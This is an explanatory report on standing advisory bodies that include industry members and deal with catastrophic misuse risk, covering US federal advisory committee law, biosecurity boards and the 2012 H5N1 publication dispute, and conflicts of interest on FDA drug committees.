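# Standing Advisory Bodies with Industry Members for Managing Catastrophic Misuse Risk

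## What these bodies are and why companies sit on them

A standing advisory body is a permanent group that gives advice or guidance but cannot make law. Governments and industries have set up such bodies for pathogens, medicines, nuclear power, industrial chemicals, synthetic DNA, computer networks and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Officials and academic scientists sit on many of them, as do employees of the companies that make or sell the technology. Much of the debate about how these bodies should work is about those employees.

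Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass casualties or comparable harm to society. For example, someone might grow a dangerous virus and release it in a crowded city, or attackers might exploit a flaw in widely used software to shut down a whole region's hospitals and power supply.

Misuse, unlike an accident, is deliberate, and an attacker may study safety guidance to find what it leaves out. The guidance therefore needs regular revision, both to close those gaps and to keep up with the technology. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal for overseeing AI developers, Ball (2025) estimated that an AI capability available only at high cost would become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, and so come within reach of many more people. A one-off inquiry is poorly suited to making these revisions, which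 is a large part of the case for making the body permanent.

### What each kind of body can compel

An advisory body cannot compel anyone. Apart from private advice to officials, its main product is shared guidance, which is a text such as a standard, a protocol or a rating scale that several organisations are asked to follow. A company that ignores the guidance faces no penalty from the body, but it may face consequences elsewhere if a customer, an insurer or a court treats the guidance as the measure of reasonable care.

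A self-regulatory organisation is a body run or funded by an industry. It sets rules for its members and may enforce them. It can fine, suspend or expel a company that has agreed to those terms, but it has no power over companies that never joined, and expulsion is a penalty only if the company benefited from membership.

A regulator gets its power from law. Within the limits of its statute, it can demand records, inspect premises, refuse a licence or impose a fine without the company's consent. An industry body has a government backstop if a public authority can step in when the body or its members fail.

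Actual arrangements mix these forms. Under Ball's scheme, private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, starts from bank supervision and proposes a government clearing house to which AI companies would report dangerous findings. He acknowledges that neither of the two US agencies he would put in charge has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents or to punish companies that withhold them, so the system would have to begin as a voluntary pilot.

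### The case for industry seats

Companies know things that officials do not. Expert panels give agencies practical guidance on how industries operate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. The guidance is cheap, since members who receive a stipend typically get $200 a day. One panel in that report brought together aircraft manufacturers and sellers of lithium-ion batteries, which can catch fire. An official would probably have struggled to work out the hazard without both parties, since each held half of the relevant facts.

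Companies also see trouble first. An AI developer runs its newest model internally before it sells it, and Mehta argues that this internal use is among the least governed parts of the field. The first people to notice a dangerous capability, or an attempt to steal the model, will therefore often be on the company's payroll. What they find may matter to competitors too. Mehta's example is a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards: one that works against a single company's system may work against similar systems elsewhere before any company's own review has caught up. A body on which all of them sit gives the warning somewhere to go. (Direct exchanges between competitors risk breaking antitrust law, as Ball points out, which is another reason for an intermediary.)

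Companies also sit on these bodies because they must carry out the guidance. Ball lists the safeguards he would expect at the frontier, including checking training data for security flaws, monitoring use for illicit requests, hardening models against jailbreaks, and giving models to the government for testing before release. He argues that only the developer could take primary responsibility for any of these. Guidance written without developers may ask for something they cannot do, or can do only on paper.

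None of this quite proves that companies need seats, since a committee can summon a company's engineers, question them for a day and send them home before it deliberates. A seat adds continuity, lets the company see the reasoning behind the advice, and gives it some commitment to the result. Sceptics reply that a seat also lets the company influence that reasoning. The two camps disagree about whether the company's cooperation is worth that influence, and the answer probably depends on how much the body could learn or achieve without that cooperation.

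### What the seats cost

The most obvious drawback is conflict of interest, a financial or professional stake that could bias a member's judgement. The usual remedy is recusal, which means withdrawing from any matter in which the member has a stake. Recusal works tolerably when the stake is narrow, such as one product out of fifty under review. It works much less well when the body's whole subject is the conduct of a handful of companies and the members come from those companies, because it would leave them few questions to discuss.

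The conflict is unusually sharp for safeguards against catastrophe, because the company pays for them now, while most of the harm they prevent would fall on other people later. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving to society is $100 million a year, five times the cost. But if the company would bear only 5 per cent of the damage, through lawsuits and lost trade, its own expected saving is $5 million a year. That is a quarter of the cost, so a manager who considers only the company's finances will reject the safeguard.

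If a safeguard costs *c*, lowers the probability of a disaster by *p*, and the disaster does harm *H*, society gains whenever *pH* > *c*. A company that bears a share *s* of the harm gains only when *spH* > *c*. A safeguard whose cost lies between *spH* and *pH* is therefore worth having but loses the company money. The share tends to be small for the largest disasters, since a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Delay shrinks it further, because the people who saved money by skipping the safeguard may have left before the company has to pay for the harm. Ball's scheme would deliberately lower the share by limiting liability for customers' misuse in exchange for a heightened standard of care. That standard would then have to motivate companies to take precautions, as fear of lawsuits did before, so it matters a good deal who writes it.

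The interests partly overlap. A disaster at one company can lead to hostile legislation that affects all of them, so each has some reason to care about the others' conduct. A company that already pays for a safeguard would also like its competitors to pay for it.

However, that second motive also gives leading companies a reason to support guidance that describes what they already do. Ball sees an advantage in starting with the leading firms, because their practices are likely to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. But a benchmark taken from existing practice includes its omissions as well as its good habits, and once it has the authority of a standard, a company can cite it as proof that it has done enough. The benchmark may also burden newcomers. Ball notes a similar problem with rules that apply above a fixed level of model capability. As the technology advances, these rules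 come to cover smaller firms that may lack the means to comply.

The extreme case is capture, in which a body meant to serve the public instead serves the industry it advises on or oversees. A committee that gets its data from companies, and whose members expect to work with those companies again, can drift into capture without bribery and while every member acts in good faith. The incentives show that capture can happen, but finding out how often it does requires examining the records of particular bodies.

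### Representative members and independent experts

US practice deals with the conflict partly by distinguishing two kinds of member. A representative member openly speaks for an interest, such as an industry, a trade union or an environmental group. An independent expert owes the government their own best judgement and normally serves as a "special government employee", a temporary status limited to 130 days of service in any 365. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) explains that these experts must file financial disclosures and resolve any conflict with the agency. Representatives do neither, and agencies do not review them for conflicts, on the reasoning that they are appointed to give a biased view.

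This is reasonable, because nobody mistakes the battery industry's delegate for a neutral party, and other members can discount what the delegate says. But the same company scientist could sit in either capacity, and where the founding law is silent, the agency's officials choose. If the agency wants her technical judgement but appoints her as a representative, it skips the review, and the public may read her opinion as that of an expert. Mehta suggests a different compromise for the working groups that would act on companies' reports. Government evaluators and outside experts would be members, technical staff from the AI companies would rotate through under recusal rules, and each group would be independent of the companies whose reports it handles.

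### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The law behind these categories dates from 1972. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) traces it to complaints in Congress that advisory committees had multiplied and operated without consistency or transparency. A Senate report at the time warned that, without public scrutiny, influence contrary to the public interest could reach federal decision-makers. The Act applies to groups that the president or an agency sets up or controls to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Agencies reported 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023.

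A committee may not meet until it has a charter. *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024) requires the charter to state the committee's objectives, the official to whom it reports, its expected cost and how often it will meet. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and there must be safeguards against improper influence by the appointing authority or any special interest. The Act sets no limit on the number of seats an industry may hold, and it leaves conflicts of interest to separate federal ethics law.

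Meetings are open by default. *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), in the government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), sets out the detailed rules, which the General Services Administration rewrote in December 2025. An agency must announce a meeting at least seven days ahead, though it may give less notice in exceptional circumstances or for national security. A federal officer approves the agenda, attends throughout and may adjourn the meeting. The public may file statements, and the committee must keep minutes even of closed sessions. To close a session, the head of the agency must find in writing that it falls under an exemption in the Government in the Sunshine Act, the general law on open meetings. One exemption protects trade secrets and commercial information, so the presence of companies is itself a common reason for closing a session.

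The risk of catastrophic misuse is another reason for secrecy. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) gave that name to the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The post *types of information hazards* summarises his categories. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, since the details themselves are dangerous. A general idea can be hazardous even without the details. Drawing attention to facts already in print can also add to the risk by showing an attacker which of them matter, and a committee's published agenda could do this. Some secrecy is therefore reasonable, but a company may also prefer silence for commercial reasons, and outsiders who cannot see the committee's discussions cannot tell which reason applies.

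The Act has broad exceptions. Its open-meeting rules generally do not apply to a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee, unless the parent adopts its advice without further discussion. The Act does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency's committees, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt other committees on security grounds. More relevant to industry bodies, the eCFR rule excludes committees that private organisations create and the executive branch does not control, meetings where a trade association presents views it has already formed, and meetings where an agency helps the private sector write guidance for itself. Companies that draft their own standard with officials in the room may therefore not have to balance the group's membership or make minutes available to the public.

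The government controls the committees that the Act does cover. Only the president or a federal officer can decide what to do with their advice. If a presidential committee publishes a report, the president must tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about it, or why he will do nothing. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that no similar requirement applies to other committees. Whoever appointed a committee's members can dismiss them at will, unless a statute or the president has provided otherwise. A committee lapses after two years if nobody renews it, and an agency head can end one earlier by finding that it has fulfilled its purpose or no longer serves it. Congress can protect a committee by writing it into law, as it had done for 58 per cent of those that existed in 2023. Even then, officials can dismiss the members without abolishing the committee. In 2025 the Department of Homeland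 Security dismissed every member of about a dozen boards.

For decades the use of these powers looked routine. Presidents ordered cuts of a third of the discretionary committees in 1993 and again in 2019. After 1997 the government closed an average of 39 committees a year and opened 47. In 2025, by Bloomberg Law's count, it closed about 160, almost a third of them against the recommendation of the agency in charge. One was the battery committee, which the Transportation Department had asked to keep. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) describes a patient on a long-COVID committee who learned by email, a few months after joining, that it had ended "effective immediately". In Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a White House spokesperson called such committees redundant and said that they had done little to inform policy during the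 pandemic. That may be true of some, but it is a weak reason to close a committee whose agency still wanted its advice. Reversing a closure is slow, because an agency that wants a discretionary committee back must show in writing that it is essential and that no other federal source could supply the advice.

### Five questions for every case

Bodies with similar names can differ a great deal in practice, and five questions bring the differences out.

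1. Who sits on the body, and who can remove them? A member whom a minister or a chief executive can dismiss at will has reason to be careful.
2. What may the body see? Some receive incident reports and confidential test results, others only what a company chooses to present.
3. What may it issue, and can it publish without permission from the government or from its own members?
4. How does it treat commercial interest: by disclosure, by recusal, by open representation, or by keeping companies off the body altogether?
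5. What happens to a company that ignores it?

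## US biosecurity boards and the bird flu papers

For about fifty years the United States has relied on standing committees of outside experts for advice on hazardous biology. The two best known are the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, founded in 1974, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the federal health department chartered in 2004. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the department's research arm and the main federal funder of biomedical science, ran both. Neither committee could make rules. Their advice carried weight mostly because NIH could make it a condition of its grants, so companies that took no grants were largely free to ignore it.

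### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In the summer of 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. Nobody yet knew whether a bacterium altered this way could spread disease if it escaped. At the group's request, NIH appointed a committee that October. The committee, known as the RAC, drew up safety guidelines that NIH issued in 1976. Its members worried far more about accidents than about misuse, but NSABB was later placed inside NIH and depended on grant conditions, as the RAC had.

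Any institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines in all such research, whoever funded it. Companies without federal money could ignore them, but most companies in the young industry said they would comply. Congress was considering bills in 1977 and 1978 to regulate private laboratories, and voluntary compliance was an argument against passing them. Some towns acted on their own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city in 1977. Companies also needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a drug, and in 1978 the FDA announced that it intended to ask makers of recombinant products for proof that they had followed the guidelines.

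Companies came before the RAC to comply with NIH's rules, which required NIH's permission to grow more than ten litres of recombinant organisms at a time, far less than a factory needs. In 1980 NIH began letting firms volunteer their plans for review and mark the parts they regarded as trade secrets. The RAC then examined plans such as Eli Lilly's for making human insulin in bacteria, partly in closed session. Some members were uneasy because they seemed to be giving a federal endorsement to plants that no federal inspector would visit. Within a few years NIH had left most decisions about scale to biosafety committees that the companies and universities appointed themselves.

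The RAC's other large task was gene therapy. From the late 1980s it held public reviews of proposals to put altered genes into patients. The FDA reviewed the same trials in private and had the legal power to stop them, so sponsors complained of duplication. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee in 1996. He kept it after protests, but in 1997 he ended its role in approving trials and left it to discuss the novel ones.

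NIH still required researchers to report injuries to it. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and NIH then checked the reports from other trials that used the same kind of virus to deliver genes. Researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. Some company sponsors had argued that such reports were confidential business information. NIH could withdraw an institution's grants for failing to report promptly, but that penalty was so severe that few researchers can have expected NIH to use it.

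On 26 April 2019, NIH changed its rules on human gene transfer with immediate effect, leaving the trials to the FDA and local committees (NIH, 2019). It also replaced the RAC with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), which was to discuss new biotechnologies in general. NExTRAC may no longer be active. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, its members presented a plan to NIH's current director, Jay Bhattacharya, who praised it, and were then confused to learn that the meeting was their last. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen (Abrams, 2026), includes NExTRAC among the committees that the health department ended or overhauled. The department closed 75 of its 273 committees in 2025. However, in late August 2026 NIH's official page, *Novel and Exceptional Technology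 and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*, still showed a charter filed in September 2025 and 14 members, one of them a former chief executive of a biotechnology company. Both accounts may be accurate, because a committee can keep its charter even if it never meets again.

The RAC no longer exists, but its guidelines are still in force. They may soon be replaced by a draft policy on research with biohazards, which NIH published in August 2026 and is taking comments on until 19 October. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) compares the old requirements with the new ones and includes compulsory templates for reporting accidents and for the minutes of local committees. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the agency prepared the draft after holding six regional listening sessions and consulting professional societies and trade associations. Industry could therefore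 give NIH its views directly, without a standing committee debating them in public.

### A board for dual-use research

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores sent to American politicians and news organisations killed five people. Two years later, a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink reported on dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but produces knowledge that someone could use to cause harm. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the policing themselves, with advice from a national board, and this led to the creation of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* presents the board as a way to ease the tension between funding agencies and the scientists they pay, by involving people with different stakes in assessing risk.

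The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members for terms of up to four years. They serve as special government employees, so even a company scientist sits as an independent expert, not as a company representative. The charter lists 21 kinds of expertise the secretary may look for, including "industry perspective" and pharmaceutical production, but neither has a guaranteed seat. Officials from federal departments sit with the voting members but have no vote. In 2012, 15 agencies sent such officials, according to NIH's *About NSABB*.

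The board has always had few company employees. Of the 22 members who signed its published explanation of its bird flu advice in early 2012, two listed company affiliations: a lawyer at GE Healthcare and the founder of a small diagnostics firm. Most members were university scientists. A few members are harder to classify. J. Patrick Fitch, listed in the roster in NSABB (2016), directed a government biodefence laboratory for Battelle, a non-profit contractor. He had no product to sell, but his employer depended on government work.

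The board advises on the subjects officials give it. Under HHS's *Charter, National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012), its purpose was to provide advice and leadership "as requested", and the most recent charter also has it advise on any additional topics the health secretary directs. The federal officer who controls its meetings and agenda is an NIH employee. The board costs an estimated $147,127 a year to run, plus a fifth of one staff member's time. It cannot stop an experiment, withdraw a grant or prevent a journal from publishing a paper.

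### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, the bird flu H5N1 had infected few people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. It did not spread readily between people. That year, two NIH-funded groups each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier, who led the group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent his to *Nature*.

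The experiments were over, so the board could affect only what others learned about them. It had made a similar decision in its first year, when it agreed to the publication of work on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. In the autumn of 2011 the government asked it to review the H5N1 papers, and members received the complete manuscripts, including the methods. They unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government made this advice public on 20 December.

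Both journals voluntarily held their papers back at the government's request. *Science* did so on the condition that there be a working system for giving the full results to the scientists and health officials who needed them. No such system existed, and creating one would have required deciding which of the world's flu laboratories qualified and keeping the details secret among them. American law made this harder, since the public might obtain documents held by federal agencies through freedom-of-information requests, and export controls are stricter on withheld research than on publicly available research. In February 2012, participants at a meeting convened by the World Health Organization, mostly flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

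The authors meanwhile revised their manuscripts to say more about laboratory safety and about how the findings could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains in nature. Fouchier also made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, contrary to what many press reports had implied.

The board reconvened in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members heard from both lead authors and other scientists, and intelligence officials gave a classified briefing. The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The government accepted the advice, and the papers appeared in May and June.

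Only the Dutch government used compulsion, insisting that Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his revised manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota who sat on the board, wrote to NIH on 12 April, accusing officials of choosing the agenda and speakers for the March meeting to produce the result that followed. The letter soon leaked. In his view, the scientists who addressed the board had a stake in seeing such work continue, and nobody with similar expertise but no such stake had answered them. He also thought the classified briefing was close to useless. NIH defended the meeting.

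The letter is one participant's account, and the second vote has innocent explanations. The manuscripts had changed. The board's options had also changed, because its first recommendation depended on a system for restricted sharing that officials had failed to build. A member who still preferred to withhold the details now had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and could honestly have chosen publication.

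Even so, Osterholm had identified a real weakness in the arrangement. NIH had paid for the experiments. In December its director, Francis Collins, and the head of its infectious disease institute, Anthony Fauci, had defended them in a newspaper article. NIH staff then organised the meeting at which the board would decide whether the results should be published. An agency in that position will tend to invite experts it already trusts, often the people it funds, though it may well believe it is being fair.

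### Scientists' interests and companies' interests

The interests involved in 2012 were mainly professional. A scientist's reputation, promotion and next grant depend on publication, and a virologist on the board had reason to fear a precedent that might later apply to her own papers. Commercial interests were much weaker. A vaccine manufacturer might have gained a little from the findings, but no company's profits depended on whether the methods were published. In the insulin case, by contrast, Eli Lilly had a factory to build and trade secrets to protect.

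NSABB's members are subject to the usual safeguards of financial disclosure and recusal, but these are much better at catching commercial interests. Financial forms do not record a belief that science should be open or a wish to see one's own field flourish. Recusal could not have solved the problem in 2012 either, because removing everyone with a professional interest in virology would have removed most of the people who understood the papers. It would have been better to add experts from other fields and to let someone other than the funder choose the speakers.

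Having few company members also made it harder for the board to judge the main benefit that supporters claimed for the papers, which was better surveillance and quicker preparation of vaccines. Manufacturers could have said how much difference the findings would make to them, and they had less reason than academic virologists to care about the precedent. A manufacturer might exaggerate the threat to sell more vaccine, but on this question its bias would at least have differed from the one already common on the board.

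### From the first dual-use policy to the 2026 ban

On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review, the government issued its first policy on federally funded dual-use research. It covered seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and required funding agencies to check for misuse risks before a manuscript existed.

NIH's list of the board's meetings shows none between November 2012 and October 2014, though it also omits the closed session of March 2012. In July 2014 NIH emailed 11 of the 23 members to tell them their service was over. Many had served since the board began and had stayed past their original terms, so the change could be defended as routine turnover, but it removed much of the board's experience at once.

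In October 2014 the White House paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful or transmissible, and asked the board how to assess them. The board reported in 2016, and in 2017 the government replaced the pause with a special review for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The board then held no listed meeting from May 2017 until January 2020.

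In 2022, officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the federal system for overseeing risky pathogen research was working. In a report approved in January 2023 and published that March, the board concluded that the system was too narrow. It recommended that reviewers consider more pathogens than those on the short official list, drop the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, and examine experiments that could reasonably be expected to produce a pandemic pathogen, even unintentionally. It also recommended extending oversight to privately funded research.

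Much of this went into the federal policy that the White House issued in May 2024, but the extension to privately funded research did not. The policy merged the separate reviews for dual-use research and pandemic pathogens and covered many more organisms. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, which gave universities and agencies a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which no earlier policy had covered.

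The replacement took more than fourteen months. *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could have severe consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible and widening the range of species it can infect. Experiments like the H5N1 studies of 2011 would very probably fall under the ban. The policy also bars funding for life-science research that involves countries or institutions of concern. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the definitions are broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, preferred investment in safer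 facilities and training. CIDRAP is the University of Minnesota centre that Osterholm directs.

If a study could produce one of the outcomes, a new body must review it before an agency funds it. The policy calls this an "independent third-party review body", and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, promises rigorous and impartial evaluation. The term "third-party" overstates the body's independence, since the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it beside outside experts. All members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and their names must be available. Their fields of expertise include developing medical countermeasures, where companies have much of the practical knowledge, but no seat is reserved for industry.

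The body has access to considerably more information than NSABB ever had. It sees each proposal's full risk assessment, hears from intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, and may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work falls outside the policy. It must report publicly each year. It can still only make recommendations, and the funding agency decides. GAO, the congressional audit office, describes two bills from March 2025 that would have gone further by creating an independent board to review high-risk research and approve its funding.

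Funding agencies impose the penalties. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and its eligibility for federal life-science money for up to five years, and a false declaration may bring further penalties. Like the RAC's guidelines, the policy reaches private work through federal funding. A university or company that receives federal life-science funds must report privately funded research of these kinds to its main funding agency every year, and the agency treats the report as confidential business information where appropriate. Companies without federal funds are only strongly encouraged to adopt similar procedures, but failure to do so may count against them if they later seek government money or contracts. An interagency working group is to consider rules for privately funded research, though according to the policy a complete ban would need legislation.

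Limits on publication remain largely voluntary. Researchers must plan how they will handle sensitive results, and the plan may include warning a journal before they submit a paper. The policy suggests that journals set up their own review procedures but does not require them to. If a privately funded laboratory produced another pair of papers like those of 2011, journal editors would again have to decide for themselves whether to publish them.

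Most of the new system does not exist yet. Counting from 20 July, agencies have until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance for researchers. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a summary for a federation of biological research societies, counts from the policy's release on 28 July, which would make each deadline about a week later. Studies that NIH flagged in 2025 stay on hold until the review body and guidance are both in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

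### The board in late 2026

Congress wrote NSABB into statute in December 2022, and the provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, requires the health secretary to maintain it. On 1 September 2026, however, the official page, NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, showed five voting members out of a possible 25, alongside 11 non-voting officials. The last meeting it listed was on 21 November 2024. The charter, filed on 7 April 2024, was due to expire after two years, and the page showed no renewal. Unless the department has renewed the charter without updating the page, the board cannot lawfully meet, even with the statute in force.

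One of the five, Shannon Benjamin, works in industry, helping to run environmental health and safety at the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks. The minutes of the board's February 2022 meeting list her among the members present (NSABB, 2022). A four-year term begun by then would have ended by February 2026, but members may stay until the secretary appoints a successor. A secretary can therefore let the board shrink without dismissing anyone.

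NSABB's last assignment has also lost its basis in policy. Under the 2024 policy, officials asked the board how to limit the risks from computer models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The questions covered how to test AI models for this ability, whether to check users' identities, and when to restrict access. Many of the people who know most about these matters work for companies. The 2026 policy does not mention NSABB. Its ban covers purely computational research only if an institution or person of concern is involved, and an interagency group of officials is responsible for monitoring such research.

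The health department gives industry a larger place on its National Biodefense Science Board, which advises on preparedness for outbreaks and attacks. Four of the board's 13 voting seats go to people representing the pharmaceutical, biotechnology and device industries. ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* (2026) invites applications from 22 October to 22 November. Successful candidates will serve unpaid as special government employees. The four industry members will therefore hold seats meant for industry representatives while owing the government independent judgement, and the department has not explained which duty comes first when the two conflict.

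## How conflicts of interest affect drug and vaccine committees

Medicine provides the best evidence on how company money affects expert advice, because researchers have counted conflicts of interest on its advisory committees and compared them with members' votes. Drug committees judge whether a product works and whether it will harm the patients who take it. Unlike bodies that advise on misuse, they don't face attackers who study their advice for gaps. But the members of both are in much the same position, since many know their subject partly because companies have paid them to work on it.

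Conflicts of interest are also easier to handle in medicine. A drug committee often considers one product made by one company, so officials can work out which members stand to gain from the vote.

### How the FDA screens its advisers

The FDA asks committees of outside scientists for advice on some of the drugs it is considering, and it can reject that advice. Most voting members serve as special government employees, so federal ethics law applies to them. Its central provision, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for government employees to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse, a minor child or an employer. The statute covers current interests, so it generally doesn't apply to a consulting contract that ended last year.

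Screening starts with disclosure. Before each meeting, voting members and consultants fill in form FDA 3410. As Lurie and colleagues (2006) explain in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, the form covers investments, employment, patents and grants, as well as consulting and speaking in the previous 12 months. An official reads out the relevant conflicts when the meeting opens. Disclosure warns listeners about a stake but does not remove it, and members tend to reveal only what the rules demand. In 2002 the FDA began to require more detail about conflicts at meetings on specific products, and members almost always supplied it. But the new guidance did not require them to name a competitor that had paid them, and the share of conflicts for which they named the competitor fell from 54 per cent to 1 per cent.

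A member with a serious stake may have to withdraw, or may attend without voting. In the mid-2000s the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000, or more than 15 per cent of their net worth, invested in an affected company. Recusal can also deprive the committee of expertise it needs. One committee had no cardiologist in the room when it discussed whether a diabetes drug damaged the heart, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. A recused member may still speak at the meeting. Lurie and colleagues found one who had withdrawn because he had invented a competing product, and who then spoke at the meeting's public session.

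The FDA can instead grant a waiver, which lets the member take part legally despite the conflict. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* gives the two grounds for a waiver: the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's integrity, or the government's need for the member outweighs the conflict. Because the member keeps the stake, the public's main protection is being able to read the waiver, which the FDA posts on its website. Congress capped conflicts on the committees in 2007 and relaxed the rules in 2012.

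A separate ethics rule, Section 502, covers ties that fall short of a legal conflict but could make a member look partial, such as an active role in a charity that the drug's maker funds. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, report that the FDA grants Section 502 waivers at 27 per cent of meetings and has never published one. Members may also fail to mention such ties. The part of the form that covers them is headed "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2 per cent of the space, and members are not asked to list them.

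The FDA's drug and vaccine committees include a nonvoting member who openly represents drug manufacturers. By law, this member must come from a part of the industry that the matter under discussion does not directly affect. The disclosure rules described in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* apply to members who are regular or special government employees, so they do not cover industry representatives. Although these representatives cannot vote, they can still argue their case in the discussion, which the FDA has said is where members have their main impact. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, announced that the agency would keep employees of the companies it regulates off its committees wherever the law allowed.

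Committee members who represent patients and consumers can also have ties to drug companies. Kanter and Mankowitz looked up these representatives at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11 per cent, the group's donors included the maker of the drug under review. These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers counted a group as unfunded whenever they could not identify its donors. They did not test whether the ties changed anyone's vote.

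### Conflicts and votes

In a study published in JAMA, Lurie and colleagues read the transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 FDA drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one voting member or consultant declared a conflict. Members withdrew in only about 1 per cent of cases. The researchers worked with Public Citizen, which had threatened in 2001 to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure, so they were not inclined to play the problem down.

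To see whether conflicts of interest affected results, the researchers recounted the votes on one yes-or-no question about a drug from each of 76 meetings, leaving out voters with conflicts. The majority position never changed. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. This is weak evidence of bias because many of the votes were unanimously in favour, and removing anyone from a unanimous majority shrinks the margin.

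Comparing people at the same meeting is more informative. At the 23 meetings with a split vote and at least one conflicted voter, people with any kind of conflict were 1.10 times as likely as their colleagues to support the drug (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). If half of the other voters favoured a drug, about 55 per cent of those with conflicts would. A typical panel had about 13 voters, and about 28 per cent of voters declared a conflict, so the bias would add roughly a fifth of a vote in the drug's favour. That would rarely decide the outcome, which fits the finding that no majority changed. The authors still thought the bias unacceptable, arguing that no court would tolerate that much in a jury.

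The average may hide meetings where conflicts mattered a great deal. In 2005 a panel considered three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, which were suspected of causing heart attacks. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three off the market. The meeting fell outside the years that Lurie and colleagues studied.

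Members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 1.20 times as likely as their colleagues to support the drug, even though they would seem to gain if it failed. The researchers also simulated the votes 100,000 times, giving each of these members the same chance of voting yes as the unconflicted voters at the same meeting. The simulated members cast about 29.5 yes votes on average, with 95 per cent of the results between 23.5 and 34.5, while the real members cast 36. For ties to the drug's own maker, the study had only 11 usable meetings, too few to show whether there was a bias.

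One possible explanation is that people who work with drug companies tend to think well of drugs in general. If so, recusal leaves much of the problem in place, because it excludes members only from decisions in which they have a particular stake, while a general sympathy for industry would affect every vote.

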